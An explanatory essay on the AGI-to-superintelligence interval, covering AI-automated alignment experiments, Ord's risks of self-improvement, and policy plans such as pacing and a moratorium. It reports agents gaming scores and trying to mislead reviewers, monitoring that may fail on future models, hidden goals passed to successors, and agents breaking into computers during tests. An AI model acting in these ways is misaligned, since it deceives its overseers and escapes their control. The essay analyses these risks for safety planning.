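Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on any one test scores zero.

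According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's summary says that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and that people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method on deception was only about 20% better than the best human one. The researchers got one attempt each, without seeing any results, whereas Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

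A second experiment is closer to what safety researchers would need after AGI, because the AI had to align a model more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

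That's an impressive result for two and a half days' work, but the experiment measured only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, while Anthropic's training has to fix many others. The two models were also close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, and AI has recently been improving by that much in less than two months. Aligning a superintelligence would mean repeating this over many generations without letting errors build up.

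An earlier experiment is a reason to be cautious about results from small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea at that scale, so the failure may be weak evidence about the approach as a whole.

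Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Today's agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, though, and Anthropic warns that its monitoring might not work as well on future models.

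The biggest limit is that somebody must first build a test for the failure. Claude could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others may be too rare or too new for anyone to have a test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes sooner.

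If the interval between AGI and superintelligence is long because AI has to learn from slow, hard-to-check experience, the hardest safety research may be slow for the same reason. Eight years would still be better than two, but might not produce four times as much progress on the most important safety problems.

### An early look at expensive systems

Researchers might be able to study human-level AI for years before it is cheap enough for most companies to use. Ord made this point in his interview with 80,000 Hours, at a time when developers were getting better answers by letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every task. A human-level system that costs ten cents an hour would change the economy very quickly, but one that costs $10,000 an hour might have little effect at first. A safety laboratory could still spend $10 million to study its behavior for 1,000 hours. His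 interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that there wouldn't be enough chips to run as many copies as a rebellion would need.

Ord doesn't expect such a system to stay expensive. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, as estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues suggest, a cost of $10,000 an hour would drop to $10 in about 2.7 to 4.3 years. That range includes the three or four years Wiblin suggested.

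The early look may be less useful than it sounds, because the developer decides who gets access. At $10,000 an hour, the most profitable use of the system might be AI research, so it could be building its own successor before outside safety researchers have the funding to study it.

In some kinds of work, AI may also never go through a stage when it costs more than people. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Those agents are not AGI, but they were already much cheaper than people when they became useful for this research.

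### Why a long interval may not be enough

AI can do serious damage without being superintelligent. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Human-level systems could do worse, especially in large numbers, and a society that had put off preparing would not be ready for them.

A slowdown would also bring rivals closer together. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

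Suppose AI gains 15 units of ability a year before AGI and a quarter of that afterwards, and a rival is nine months, or about 11 units, behind when the leader reaches AGI. If the rival slows down at the same level, it stays nine months behind, but nine months of progress is then less than three units. If it can keep copying the leader's models at the old pace, it catches up in a year. The falling price of matching an existing model makes copying easier.

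Several companies and at least two countries could have human-level AI for most of an eight-year interval. Any safety agreement would need to include all of them, and a company that slowed down alone would quickly lose its lead. Google released four frontier models in the autumn of 2026, the last one 12 days before Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model.

A calm few years after AGI might also persuade people that the danger had passed. Governments often act only after something has gone wrong, and slow progress gives them an excuse to wait. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against relying entirely on comfortable futures just because they seem probable. Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and it should also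 start building earthworks to divert the lava, because it may have time to finish them.

### Ord's four dangers of self-improvement

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he gives four reasons why AI that speeds up its own development could be extremely dangerous. These reasons make up most of the case for fearing a short interval.

AI may speed up capabilities research more than it speeds up safety research or public debate. Suppose superintelligence would take eight years after AGI without AI assistance, but AI makes capabilities research four times as fast, so the interval falls to two years. If AI also makes safety research four times as fast, researchers still get eight years' worth of safety work done before superintelligence arrives. If AI only doubles the speed of safety research, they get four years' worth done.

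**A misaligned AI with hidden goals might build them into its successors.** A long interval doesn't remove this danger and might increase it by adding handovers from one model to the next. If each handover has a 2% chance of passing on hidden goals, the total risk is about 8% over four handovers and 28% over 16. But people would also have more time to inspect each model. If that cut the risk at each handover to 0.5%, 16 handovers would carry about the same total risk as the original four.

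If AI progress speeds up, society could lose its warning shots, which are accidents that are bad but survivable. People made cars safer by learning from such accidents. If companies release a model every six months, they will release ten during five years of progress at the normal pace, but only two if that progress happens in one year. AI could then go from harmless mistakes to catastrophic ones without anything in between to alarm the public.

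**The leader could get too far ahead.** A company that is three months behind normally stays three months behind. But if the leader automates its research first and becomes ten times as fast, it makes two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months before its rival automates too. One company or country could then become far more powerful than all the others. Ord thinks a country that feared this might attack first, as it might attack a missile-defence system that was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

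A long interval would leave more developers close to the front, making it easier to avoid a runaway leader but harder to get everyone to agree on safety. Whether a runaway leader or a lack of agreement is worse depends on whether a single leader would use its advantage to be careful. Ord doubts that it would, because competition has already led him to expect companies to cut corners.

### Plans that can survive a wrong forecast

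Forecasts of the interval range from months to decades, so a safety plan should still do some good if the forecast it relies on is wrong.

| Plan | If the interval is shorter than expected | If it is longer than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for AGI, then do most of the safety work | Most of the work comes too late | Researchers can study real systems, but AGI may already have done harm |
| Slow the pace of AI development (Amodei) | Could double the time available, if everyone complies | Adds proportionally less time and delays some benefits |
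| Ban superintelligence until society decides otherwise (Ord) | Countries may not agree in time | Countries have time to negotiate, but developers may stockpile chips |
| Prepare before AGI (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Some protections are ready | Some of the work will need updating |

#### Slowing the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei considers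 stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

A waiting period helps most when the interval is short. If superintelligence is six generations beyond AGI, then AGI and each of the next five models would have to wait before helping to build a successor, which would add 12 to 18 months in total. That would at least double a one-year interval but lengthen an eight-year interval by less than a fifth. The real delay would probably be smaller, because older models could continue research during the wait.

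Anthropic has started testing a 14-day version, which would add only 12 weeks on the same assumptions. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, although smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News reports both measures in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and related work, joining dozens who have already moved.

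A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Those limits would slow the last stage of development, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply to every large step along the way.

Pacing's obvious weakness is that rivals might not join in. Amodei accepts this and wants the rules to be law. One critic, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, replied that the regulator would then be the plan's single point of failure, because nobody has explained how to keep its officials honest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei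 thinks, an extra year might not be enough to solve it.

Governments would also need ways to check that companies were complying. In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the tools to deliberately slow the whole industry don't exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If the tools take several years to develop, work on them has to start well before AGI for slowing the industry to be possible in a short interval.

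#### A moratorium

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause ends automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't decided what the moratorium should limit. It could cap AI's ability, how much AI may improve each year, or the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

His hope for an agreement between the US and China depends partly on progress being gradual. He expects that as AI gets closer to superintelligence, leaders will see the threat for themselves and act to protect their own countries. That is plausible if the interval is long, but if it's short, leaders may see little until it is too late to negotiate, so the plan is weakest when a ban would be most urgent.

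Each side would also have to prove that it was keeping its word. Ord points out that the US and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips. The bomber idea took years of thought, which is another reason to start early.

A long moratorium has a different risk, because computing power could keep growing while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate, there would be nearly 400 times as much after five years. If governments then lifted the ban, several developers with enormous data centres could be just below the limit, and they might reach superintelligence very quickly. Ord suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies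 that make essential chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a ban could get easier to keep over time, as investors lost interest and people came to see breaking it as wrong.

#### Preparing before AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that society shouldn't leave every problem to a superintelligence, even a trustworthy one, because some problems will arrive before it does and others can only be solved early. For example, countries may agree to share the benefits of AI while nobody knows who will control it, but whoever gains control would have much less reason to agree afterward.

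They recommend several steps that governments could start now:

- Spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, so that no small group can control them all.
- Build and test AI tools that help officials make decisions, and remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using them.
- Begin work on new areas of law, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.

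Most of this would be useful whether the interval turned out to be one year or ten. The main drawback of a long interval is that some early work would go out of date. For example, officials might write detailed rules for today's language models and then find that AGI works quite differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend staying ready to adapt, which is easier with general institutions than with detailed technical rules.

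The three plans are compatible. Preparation could provide the inspectors and monitoring tools that pacing needs, and pacing could allow time to negotiate a moratorium. A government that can start with only one plan should probably choose preparation, because it depends least on guessing the interval correctly and the other two can't work without some preparation.

#### Deciding when to change course

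Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance what evidence would make governments revise their plans. Their examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that "substantially" automates more than half of AI research.

It is already hard to tell whether that second trigger has been met. By Anthropic's index, Claude leads 26% of the work, only about half of what the trigger requires. But if doing large parts of a task counts as substantial automation, Anthropic met the trigger some time ago.

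Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. That would be harder to argue about, but it would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning later in training. Sarma and colleagues favour combining several imperfect measures and checking them more than once a year. AI companies hold the most useful figures but may not want to publish them while their rivals withhold theirs, so governments may have to arrange for all the companies to report at once.
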